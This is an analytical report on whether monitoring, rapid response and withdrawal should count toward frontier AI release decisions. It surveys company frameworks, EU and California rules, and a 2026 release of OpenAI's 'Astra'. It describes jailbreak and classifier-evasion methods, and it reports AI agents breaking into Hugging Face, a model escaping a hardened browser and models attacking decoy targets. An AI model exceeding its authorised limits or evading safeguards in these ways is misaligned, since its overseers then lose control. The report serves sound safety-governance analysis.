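# Counting post-deployment controls in AI safety cases and capability thresholds

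## Capability thresholds, safety cases and the controls that act after release

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Most have also published capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their ordinary precautions are no longer enough. A model that reaches a threshold may be released only with adequate protection, but people disagree about what counts as adequate protection. Some protections block harmful requests immediately, while others work only after release, when staff notice and correct problems. It is an open question whether companies should count these later corrections when deciding whether to release a model.

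In a hypothetical case, a developer finds that its new model, with all safeguards off, could give substantial help with a biological weapon to someone with an undergraduate science degree. The developer has promised not to release such a model without adequate protection. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a filter to catch what the refusals miss. Both work well, but skilled testers got through after days of trying. The developer then offers a team to monitor traffic for misuse and fix weaknesses as they appear, and a plan to withdraw the model if the fixes fail. If the refusals and filter alone fall slightly short of adequate protection, do the team and the plan make up the difference?

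In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under heightened safeguards because it could not rule out that they were necessary, given how well the model did in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It is hard to say how easily those safeguards could be broken, because the best numbers concern earlier versions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, which took them 50 hours on average, with an estimated minimum of 33. Anthropic warned that the filters it deployed, which were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, might be less robust.

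"Good but breakable" seems a fair description, and it fits other companies' models too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that safeguards were improving but could still bypass them in every system it had tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. If no filter is perfect, a developer faces some version of the opening decision whenever it wants to release a model with dangerous abilities.

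### Thresholds, risk and credit

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers duties, such as stronger safeguards or a halt, when a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found such thresholds in nine.

Testers usually want to know what the model can do pre-mitigation, before anyone applies a safeguard. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the pre-mitigation model as "helpful-only", meaning that it is trained to answer every request. Testers use this version because a model that fails a weapons test by refusing to answer still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round the safeguards) can bring it out. The worst case is a universal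 jailbreak, which is reusable and works on nearly any forbidden request.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the developer's safeguards and controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, describes the usual process in its report on mitigations. Developers first check whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and ask whether the residual risk is acceptable.

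To get from the pre-mitigation figure to the residual one, decision-makers have to give each control some credit, meaning the reduction in estimated risk they attribute to it. Invented numbers can illustrate the opening decision. Suppose the unprotected model carries 100 units of expected harm a year and the company tolerates 5. Refusals and filters bring the figure down to 10. The developer estimates that monitoring, repair and possible withdrawal would remove 60% of the remainder, leaving 4. The release then depends entirely on whether that 60% counts. Nobody has figures this precise for a real model. In 2025, Anthropic judged confident numbers about catastrophic CBRN risk infeasible and applied a largely qualitative standard. But people making a qualitative judgement still have to give each control some weight, even if nobody writes it down.

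### Lacking an ability, or containing it

A developer can defend a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into four parts: objective, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough"; the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments connect the objective to the evidence, and the scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The default assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case.

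The illustrative safety case includes monitoring under its scope, where an AI assistant watches activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The conclusion therefore holds only while somebody keeps the monitoring running, whether or not the rest of the argument refers to it.

Critics say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accepts safety cases but thinks that those for AI need better foundations, and draws on the methods of older safety-critical industries to provide them.

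*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four types of argument that a safety case can contain, two of which matter for the opening decision. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support this claim, testers design tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, fine-tune the model to do them as well as it can, and show that it still fails. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that the measures around it keep anyone from using it to do so. Google DeepMind researchers apply the same division to misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

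The developer in the opening decision can no longer make the inability argument, because its own tests refute it. In *An Example Safety Case*, Clymer and colleagues start from the same position and write that once the model without safeguards offers meaningful help, the developer has to show that safeguards reduce the risk to the level a less capable model would pose.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post critical of the developers' claims, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI changed their safety arguments within a few months in 2025. They went from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to saying that their best models might have them and that safeguards contained the danger. The post rates the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI as decent, though short of a full safety case, and calls xAI's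 claims dubious. This shift makes it important to define what counts as a control, because a control argument depends on the controls working, whereas an inability argument depends little on a monitoring team.

### Preventive safeguards and post-deployment controls

A preventive safeguard stops a harmful request or action as it happens. Refusal training does this, and so does a classifier, a second model that reads the traffic and blocks what it judges dangerous. A post-deployment control works after release by noticing trouble and correcting it. There are three:

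- Monitoring looks for misuse and for new weaknesses, in the company's own traffic or on public forums and black markets.
- Rapid response repairs a safeguard or restricts access soon after a weakness or misuse comes to light. Banning an account belongs here.
- Withdrawal removes the model, or a dangerous function of it, from some or all users.

The term "post-deployment controls" can mislead, since a blocking classifier also acts only once the model has users. The two groups differ in whether something has to go wrong before they can act. A classifier can block the first dangerous request it sees, but a repair team has nothing to fix until a failure occurs or someone finds a vulnerability.

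Two existing classifications group these controls differently, and neither was designed to settle what should count towards a release. The Frontier Model Forum has a single category, "detection and intervention", which ranges from blocking an answer to flagging a conversation for human review and reporting a user to the police. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* separates system safeguards, which keep people who have access from getting harmful behaviour from the system, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from getting access. It also includes maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. Much of monitoring and rapid response would fall under maintenance, while a ban would be an access safeguard.

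Classifiers are hard to categorize because the same software can both prevent harm and monitor for it. In the set-up that Clymer and colleagues imagine, classifiers check each request and each answer, block the harmful ones immediately, and log the incident. The logs are a form of monitoring. Repeated incidents lead to a suspended account and then a ban, and jailbreaks that the output classifier identifies become training data for an update every 24 hours. It makes sense to credit the two functions separately, counting the block as prevention and the log only for any correction that follows from it.

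Splitting it this way shows how a developer who gives full credit to both the classifier and the monitoring can count one detector twice. When the classifier misses a dangerous request, it neither blocks nor logs it, so a monitoring team that relies on those logs sees nothing unusual. The monitoring then fails on exactly the requests where it was supposed to help.

Anthropic's arrangement partly avoids this. Alongside the real-time classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic runs offline monitors that review the traffic later. These can be more accurate because no user is waiting for an answer, but they cannot intervene immediately. Bug bounties and outside threat-intelligence firms add ways to find problems that do not depend on the classifier. This makes the controls more independent, though two AI monitors reading the same conversation may still miss the same things.

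### Four steps, and how each can fail

Employing a monitoring team does not in itself reduce risk, except perhaps by deterring some attackers. A post-deployment control reduces harm only if four things happen in order. Suppose a universal jailbreak for the model in the opening decision starts to circulate on a private forum.

Someone at the company has to detect the misuse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers relying on a prompted language model are easy to evade if the attacker breaks a request into innocent-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts. Privacy limits on keeping logs further reduce what the company can see.

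Someone with authority has to decide how serious the jailbreak is and choose a remedy. Anthropic considers how widely known a jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what a fix would cost, and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. These factors are sensible, but they also give a cautious manager, or one under pressure from a large customer, reasons to wait.

Engineers have to make the change. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that responding to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may take weeks to months.

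The change also has to take effect, meaning that it stops the harm. One of Anthropic's methods generates many variations on an observed jailbreak and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic reports that this sharply reduces the success of similar attacks but does less against dissimilar ones. A repair also can't stop people from using instructions they have already copied.

The control fails if any one step fails. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the control works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The delays also add up. The response time runs from the start of the problem to an effective correction, and it matters relative to the time to harm, which runs from the same point to damage that nobody can then prevent.

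The steps also show how the three controls depend on one another. Monitoring covers detection and little else. Rapid response and withdrawal are ways to act on a problem, but they can start only after monitoring or a chance tip reveals it. The monitoring team and the withdrawal plan in the opening decision are therefore parts of one protection, and a developer that presents them as two separate layers overstates its safeguards.

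### Where credit can enter

People who argue about counting post-deployment controls are sometimes arguing about different decisions. These controls can be counted at three points, and counting them has a different effect at each.

One decision is whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. If post-deployment controls counted here, the developer could say that its model, as customers will use it, poses 4 units of risk and is therefore below the threshold. But nobody has to examine the controls until a model crosses the threshold, so a model could escape scrutiny because of a monitoring plan that nobody had checked. Measuring ability before mitigations are applied prevents this, and some frameworks define their thresholds that way.

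Post-deployment controls can also count when a developer decides whether its safeguards suffice for release, as in the opening decision. By then the developer has already dealt with the capability threshold and is judging how much risk remains. Anthropic counted these controls at this point in 2025. It argued that its safeguards reduced the main threat both by making universal jailbreaks harder to produce and by enabling the company to notice and respond quickly when one appeared. Because the standard was qualitative, it is hard to say how much the argument depended on noticing and responding, or whether blocking alone would have been enough.

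The last decision is whether a release may continue. Buhl and colleagues treat a safety case as a living document, which the developer should revise when, for instance, a new jailbreak turns up. Clymer and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, propose that auditors continuously check whether the case still holds and revoke certification if it does not. By this time the company can count the jailbreaks it caught and measure how long the repairs took, whereas before release it had only drills and estimates. Someone who gives monitoring no credit for reducing risk at release can still insist on it here as a source of information, because without it nobody would know that the case had failed.

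Three answers to the opening decision follow, depending on how much of the developer's claimed 60% counts at the point of release.

Giving full credit would mean treating the monitoring team and the withdrawal plan like any other safeguard and accepting the developer's estimate of how much they reduce risk, if the evidence for it is sound. Residual risk would then be 4 units, below the limit of 5, so the developer would release the model.

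If the controls that act after release received no credit, the figure would stay at 10, the level reached with refusals and filters alone. The developer would have to strengthen them until they met the limit on their own, and would probably still have to keep the monitoring team.

Under limited credit, a safety case would count part of the reduction if it met conditions such as a tested response time, and there would be a cap on how far the controls could make up for weak blocking. If the conditions supported a cut of 30%, the figure would be 7, and the developer would delay the model's release until it had a better filter.

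## What developers' frameworks and the law count at present

No major framework sets how much credit a developer can get for a monitoring team or a withdrawal plan, and neither do the EU's or California's rules for advanced AI. Most developers measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, so monitoring can count only later, when someone judges, usually with a lot of discretion, whether the protection is good enough for release.

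### OpenAI's separate judgement on safeguards

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to score each risk before and after mitigation and to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). It changed its method in version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which described re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model as a flawed approach. This change made it easier to count post-deployment controls, because a repeated capability test can show that a filter works but can't measure the effect of later account bans or repairs.

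Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability thresholds for each area, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI doesn't count safeguards when it determines whether a model has reached either threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools attached, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers could get from the model.

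OpenAI considers post-deployment controls in a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to particular safeguards, gives evidence that they work and assesses the residual risk. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that OpenAI does not define numerically.

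An appendix shows what could persuade the group. For misuse, OpenAI sets out three claims:

- Robustness means that users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring means that staff and automated systems catch misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access means that the people who can use the model won't misuse it in the relevant way.

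OpenAI writes that each plausible known route to harm needs "one or more" of these claims to cover it. Read literally, this would give monitoring full credit, because it could cover a route by itself even if the refusals were weak. However, OpenAI calls its examples illustrative, and the Safety Advisory Group could ask for more. The literal reading is also in tension with another part of the framework, where OpenAI says it tracks only risks whose harms are "instantaneous or irremediable".

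The suggested evidence for monitoring is fairly concrete. Testers can measure how much misuse the detectors catch and how many of their alarms are false. The company can check whether its human reviewers meet agreed deadlines, time the repair of a known jailbreak, and count the accounts testers open unnoticed. But repair time starts when somebody learns of the jailbreak, whereas response time, as defined earlier, starts when the problem does. A company that patches every jailbreak within a day of learning about it could still have a response time of more than a month if it takes a month to notice one.

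"Usage monitoring" is also a mixed category. OpenAI includes investigations and bans, but also automatic blocking of unsafe requests, which is a preventive safeguard. A strong result might therefore come mostly from the blocking. OpenAI's examples don't include withdrawing the whole model. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

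The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision and can accept residual risk without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had neither a Critical standard nor a Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

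### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

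OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security requirements, and extended monitoring to all use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, and it was not a complete halt. OpenAI had not yet designated the model Critical, so the halt rule may not have strictly applied, though the company has also said that it treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out.

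A second problem was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold, as did many Astra workloads that had not yet moved to more secure systems.

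By then monitoring had become a large expense, and OpenAI estimated that it added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The company also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

On 1 September, before the rewrite, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for Astra to be released.

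For a model at this level, OpenAI said that safeguards against misuse must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing dangerous exploits and attacks. To guard against a model that acts without authorisation, it required both a very high standard of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended, and rapid detection and containment as a second layer.

The measures it described, and the evidence it gave for them, were uneven:

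| Measure for Astra | Type | Evidence in the September announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Preventive | Refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests; the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| Classifiers, with stricter limits for higher-risk accounts | Preventive | Testing described, with no success rate |
| Advanced cyber functions for a small group at first | Preventive | A description of the access plan |
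| Training to stay within authorised limits | Preventive | No attempts to attack decoy targets, against attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol in 56% of tests |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity | Preventive if they stop the act itself, post-deployment if they contain it afterwards | Description only |
| Offline detection and disruption of misuse | Post-deployment | Description only |
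| Round-the-clock rapid response | Post-deployment | Description only |

All the success rates are for preventive safeguards. Judging by what OpenAI published, its decision relied mainly on refusals, alignment training and restricted access, with the later controls as support. It's hard to be sure, because 8.5% of the requests in the jailbreak tests got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI did not say how many of those it expected the classifiers to block or the response team to handle. It did say that its misalignment monitors "cannot replace good alignment", which sounds closer to giving the monitors limited credit than to the "one or more" wording of 2025.

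The access limits probably mattered a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported from a company briefing that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. It planned to open the general version, which refuses advanced cyber requests, to paying users over the following days. A small initial rollout also makes monitoring easier because there are fewer accounts to watch.

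Whether all this satisfied the halt rule depends on what it means to "specify" a standard. OpenAI had named the threats and the kinds of safeguard it wanted, but the announcement set no minimum refusal rate or maximum response time for a future Critical model. Astra passed, but without such limits an outsider can't work out what would have made it fail.

### OpenAI's other documents

OpenAI does not appear to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. In late September it issued guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, but these do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

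Two later publications give more detail about the controls without replacing the 2025 text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of internal monitoring, from probes that read a model's internal activity to automated investigations, backed by human responders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the stages a model goes through, with a safety review before each. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely when staff use them. For outside users, it adds protection against misuse. Blocking safeguards and monitoring are now separate layers, an improvement on the mixed category in the 2025 text.

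OpenAI explains how it meets its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it announced this framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It bars the company from deploying a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level unless the company adds enough mitigation. The company must also record why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Monitoring after launch serves mainly to help the company notice when it needs further measures.

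Harmful manipulation is an exception. OpenAI argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like post-deployment monitoring "rather than model evaluations before deployment", and it has no settled scale for measuring a model's ability in this area. Here monitoring replaces the measurement of danger, which goes further than giving monitoring full credit for offsetting a measured danger. The same argument would not apply to biological weapons, for which OpenAI does have tests.

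OpenAI has since proposed giving monitoring an even earlier role. On 30 November 2026 it called for developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and the first criterion would be the ability to monitor a system's behaviour, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна's report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. No developer has to follow the proposal.

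### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time set a detailed deployment standard for that level, which required Anthropic to show that the system would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Testers had to demonstrate that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently, and the safeguards had to be layered.

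Under a separate rapid response requirement, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix any breach quickly enough to stop the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was staying within the accepted range, and review that evidence regularly.

Anthropic had to meet all of these requirements, whereas OpenAI's claims can be alternatives. Anthropic could not have used success on one requirement, such as fast repair, to excuse failure on another, such as testing. But response speed could still affect the judgement on robustness, because the tests assessed whether attackers could get dangerous help "consistently", and that depends partly on how long a jailbreak survives. The policy would have required the developer in the opening decision to have the monitoring team, but would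 not have established whether the team could reduce the risk from 10 units to 4.

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports and sets out planned improvements in Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It also dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

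Under the old pledge, a finding that safeguards were inadequate had a fixed consequence, so it mattered a great deal whether credit for monitoring changed the finding. Under version 3.0, such a finding may lead to a pause, or only to a published admission and a plan to improve. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Whether such provisions lower the standard before release is a separate dispute.

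### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind bases its release decision on a safety case. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. For a model that could be misused at such a level, the company develops a set of safeguards and a case that they are adequate. Its examples include both types of safeguard, with safety training and user verification listed alongside monitoring, account moderation, and the detection and patching of jailbreaks. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release, and the company updates the case afterwards. The framework does not require reviewers to give a patching team less weight than a model's refusals, though they may discount the team's work if they find the evidence for it weak.

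xAI took a different route in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. For biological and chemical weapons, its main criterion was that the deployed system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Testers apply this measure with the safeguards on. Monitoring can't improve such a score, since the score records only whether the system answered. If a serious threat arose after release, xAI planned to revoke the accounts involved, contact law enforcement and, if necessary, shut the system down temporarily. These are contingency plans, and a release that satisfied the answer-rate criterion would not depend on them.

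| Developer and text | Threshold judged with safeguards off? | Post-deployment controls named | Evidence expected | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Misuse monitoring, investigations, bans, jailbreak repair | Detection tests, review deadlines, time to patch, success of test attackers | Chief executive or designee, on advice; the board can reverse |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Yes | Monitoring, rapid repair, reports to law enforcement | Attack tests, plus a showing that repairs would come promptly enough | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
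| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes; levels assume no mitigation | Monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching | A safety case, with tests of the safeguards | A corporate governance body |
| xAI, August 2025 | No; the main weapons criterion tests the protected system | Account revocation, temporary shutdown | Answer rate on restricted questions | xAI, with an owner assigned to each risk |

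The last column is the most uniform because each company decides for itself whether its controls are good enough, even where outsiders supply some of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has begun to expand this outside evidence by giving four organisations access to its internal models and systems. They will publish findings, but publishing findings does not give them a veto.

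### The EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms of the kind discussed here. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). A company that signs the Code must define risk tiers by what its models can do, although it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is.

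Mitigations count towards that decision. The Code's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring them, and releasing a model in stages. It does not rank prevention above correction or cap the credit for either. But signatories have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone circumvents or disables the mitigations. A developer that counted its full 60% and landed just under the limit would have trouble showing such a margin, so the Code tends to favour limited credit, although it does not specify an amount.

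Signatories must also keep gathering evidence after release. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must act, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Code therefore treats withdrawal as a duty that arises once the risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't rule out the argument that a company's readiness to withdraw a model reduces the initial risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply mitigations, and review whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment. They must also explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk and has no rule on whether monitoring can offset a dangerous ability. Under this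 statute, a developer could choose any of the three answers to the opening decision, provided it described its approach truthfully and followed it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and what the attorney general called a pattern of "loss of control", though it is unclear whether the case will test this law.

Both regimes require incident reports. Under the Code, a signatory must make its first report within two to 15 days of learning that its model may have been involved in an incident, and the shortest deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reportable events involve actual harm or a serious security failure. A universal jailbreak that the company fixed before anyone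 got hurt would probably not have to be reported, so regulators may hear least about the cases that would show whether rapid response works.

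## The case for counting post-deployment controls

Frameworks and laws don't specify how much credit post-deployment controls should get, so a developer that wants full credit has to argue for it. The argument is that companies measure dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for them to limit harm, so a release decision should take into account a monitoring team that prevents some of that harm. The researchers whose work supports parts of this argument mostly attach conditions to it.

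### Capability is not risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Risk depends on a model's capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, their skill, their access to the model and how well society has prepared. The paper therefore calls capability an "imperfect proxy for risk", though *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it is a common one. A company that asks only whether a model could contribute to a disaster, and not how likely that is, may set its thresholds too strictly.

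Suppose two companies release identical models. One lets anybody use its model anonymously, while the other checks identities, watches for misuse and bans offenders within hours. A test of the models alone would give both the same score, although the second company's release is surely less dangerous.

Some industries avoid this problem by limiting the risk itself. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the simplest version of such a limit for AI, Koessler and colleagues write, a company could choose any safety measures that brought the risk below the limit before it went ahead. By that standard, a reduction in risk that the developer in the opening decision achieves by banning accounts counts as much as an equal reduction from a filter.

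Others also want to judge models by their effect in the world. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much a model adds to the harm people could already do with conventional tools. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind researchers expect thresholds to change partly because society adapts to new abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, according to text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

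The principle is hard to dispute, but it only helps a developer whose risk estimates can be trusted. Koessler and colleagues don't think risk estimates deserve much trust yet, because there is little data from past incidents and companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. This approach leaves room for post-deployment controls in the release decision, but it doesn't support a developer that cites a monitoring plan to argue that its model never crossed the threshold.

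### Safeguards weaken after release

A filter may face a few hundred testers before release and millions of users afterwards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that new ways to evade safeguards will emerge and that more people will try. Suppose each skilled attacker independently had a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month. Ten testers would together have about a 10% chance of finding one, while 500 attackers would be almost certain to. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, other people can use it without much skill.

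In the invented figures from the opening decision, the model's expected harm is 10 units a year with refusals and filters working and 100 without them. If a universal jailbreak disabled these safeguards, expected harm for the year would be 55 units if the company took six months to fix them, and 17.5 if it took one month. (This assumes that the danger jumps as soon as the jailbreak appears, which is too pessimistic for slow kinds of attack.) A safety case that leaves out the response team would give 10 units for both the slow company and the fast one, a figure that describes only the day of release.

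Feakins and colleagues similarly call for "through-life consideration" of what a system can do. *Deployment Corrections* draws on incident response in cybersecurity to plan for cases where risk management before release falls short, including when a model becomes very dangerous only after deployment.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest, proposing to watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block whole families of them instead of seeking a perfect filter. It notes that attackers have publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, and that a decade of work on the same problem in computer vision has made little progress. Davies likewise reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, that every system tested could be broken, although for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

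To test the idea, they attacked three protected models with six jailbreaking strategies and tried five repair methods, each using a few examples of successful attacks. The best method retrained the input filter on 1,000 imitations of each strategy, written by a language model. With only one example per strategy, this method reduced the success rate of similar attacks by an average of 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. The filter refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

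These numbers are impressive, but they cover only the repair, one of the four steps that a post-deployment control needs. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they counted how many examples a repair needed, not how many hours it took. They also warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. It works better when an attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, because the company then has a chance to respond before the attacker finishes.

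### Credit as a reason to invest

Crediting a company's monitoring team would also give the company a reason to build a good one. If the team can't help the company get permission to release a model, the team is purely a cost, and the company will spend its safety budget on measures that count toward approval.

Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that if regulators limit risk and leave the methods to companies, companies have a continuing incentive to invent better and cheaper safety measures. Buhl and colleagues similarly say that one advantage of safety cases is that developers can choose the methods best suited to a particular system. Both arguments extend naturally to monitoring teams, though neither group discusses them specifically.

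The incentive argument seems the weakest part of the case. Companies have other reasons to monitor, such as legal duties, fear of scandal and the wish to keep their own systems secure. OpenAI accepted a computing overhead of roughly 20% on monitored activity while dealing with the Hugging Face breach, even though its framework had not changed the credit available for monitoring. The incentive could also backfire if a company spent less on blocking because it expected the response team to make up the difference.

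### From jailbreak tests to attackers' time

All of this supports giving post-deployment controls some weight in a safety case, but a company still needs a way to work out how much. Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Security Institute, offered a method in their May 2025 example safety case. Their hypothetical developer worries about novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if it takes more than two weeks.

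The method assesses safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they take up. Experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need to make. Testers then try to get answers by any means a novice could use, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). This produces an evasion-cost curve for each tester, which relates the time spent getting round the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines these curves and extends them to cover longer efforts.

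Bans and repairs affect the curve too. Banning testers would interrupt their work, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds to their score the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a separate team measures. In real use, the developer updates its models with repairs every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could finish all the requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore also runs the repair process after every three fulfilled requests, assuming a novice couldn't use more than three answers a day.

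This is the paper's best support for full credit. A ban that adds five days to an attacker's work counts exactly as much as a refusal that does the same, and both figures come from tests. Testing the layers together also reduces double counting when a classifier and a monitoring team share a detector, provided that repairs in the test rely on the same detectors as repairs in deployment.

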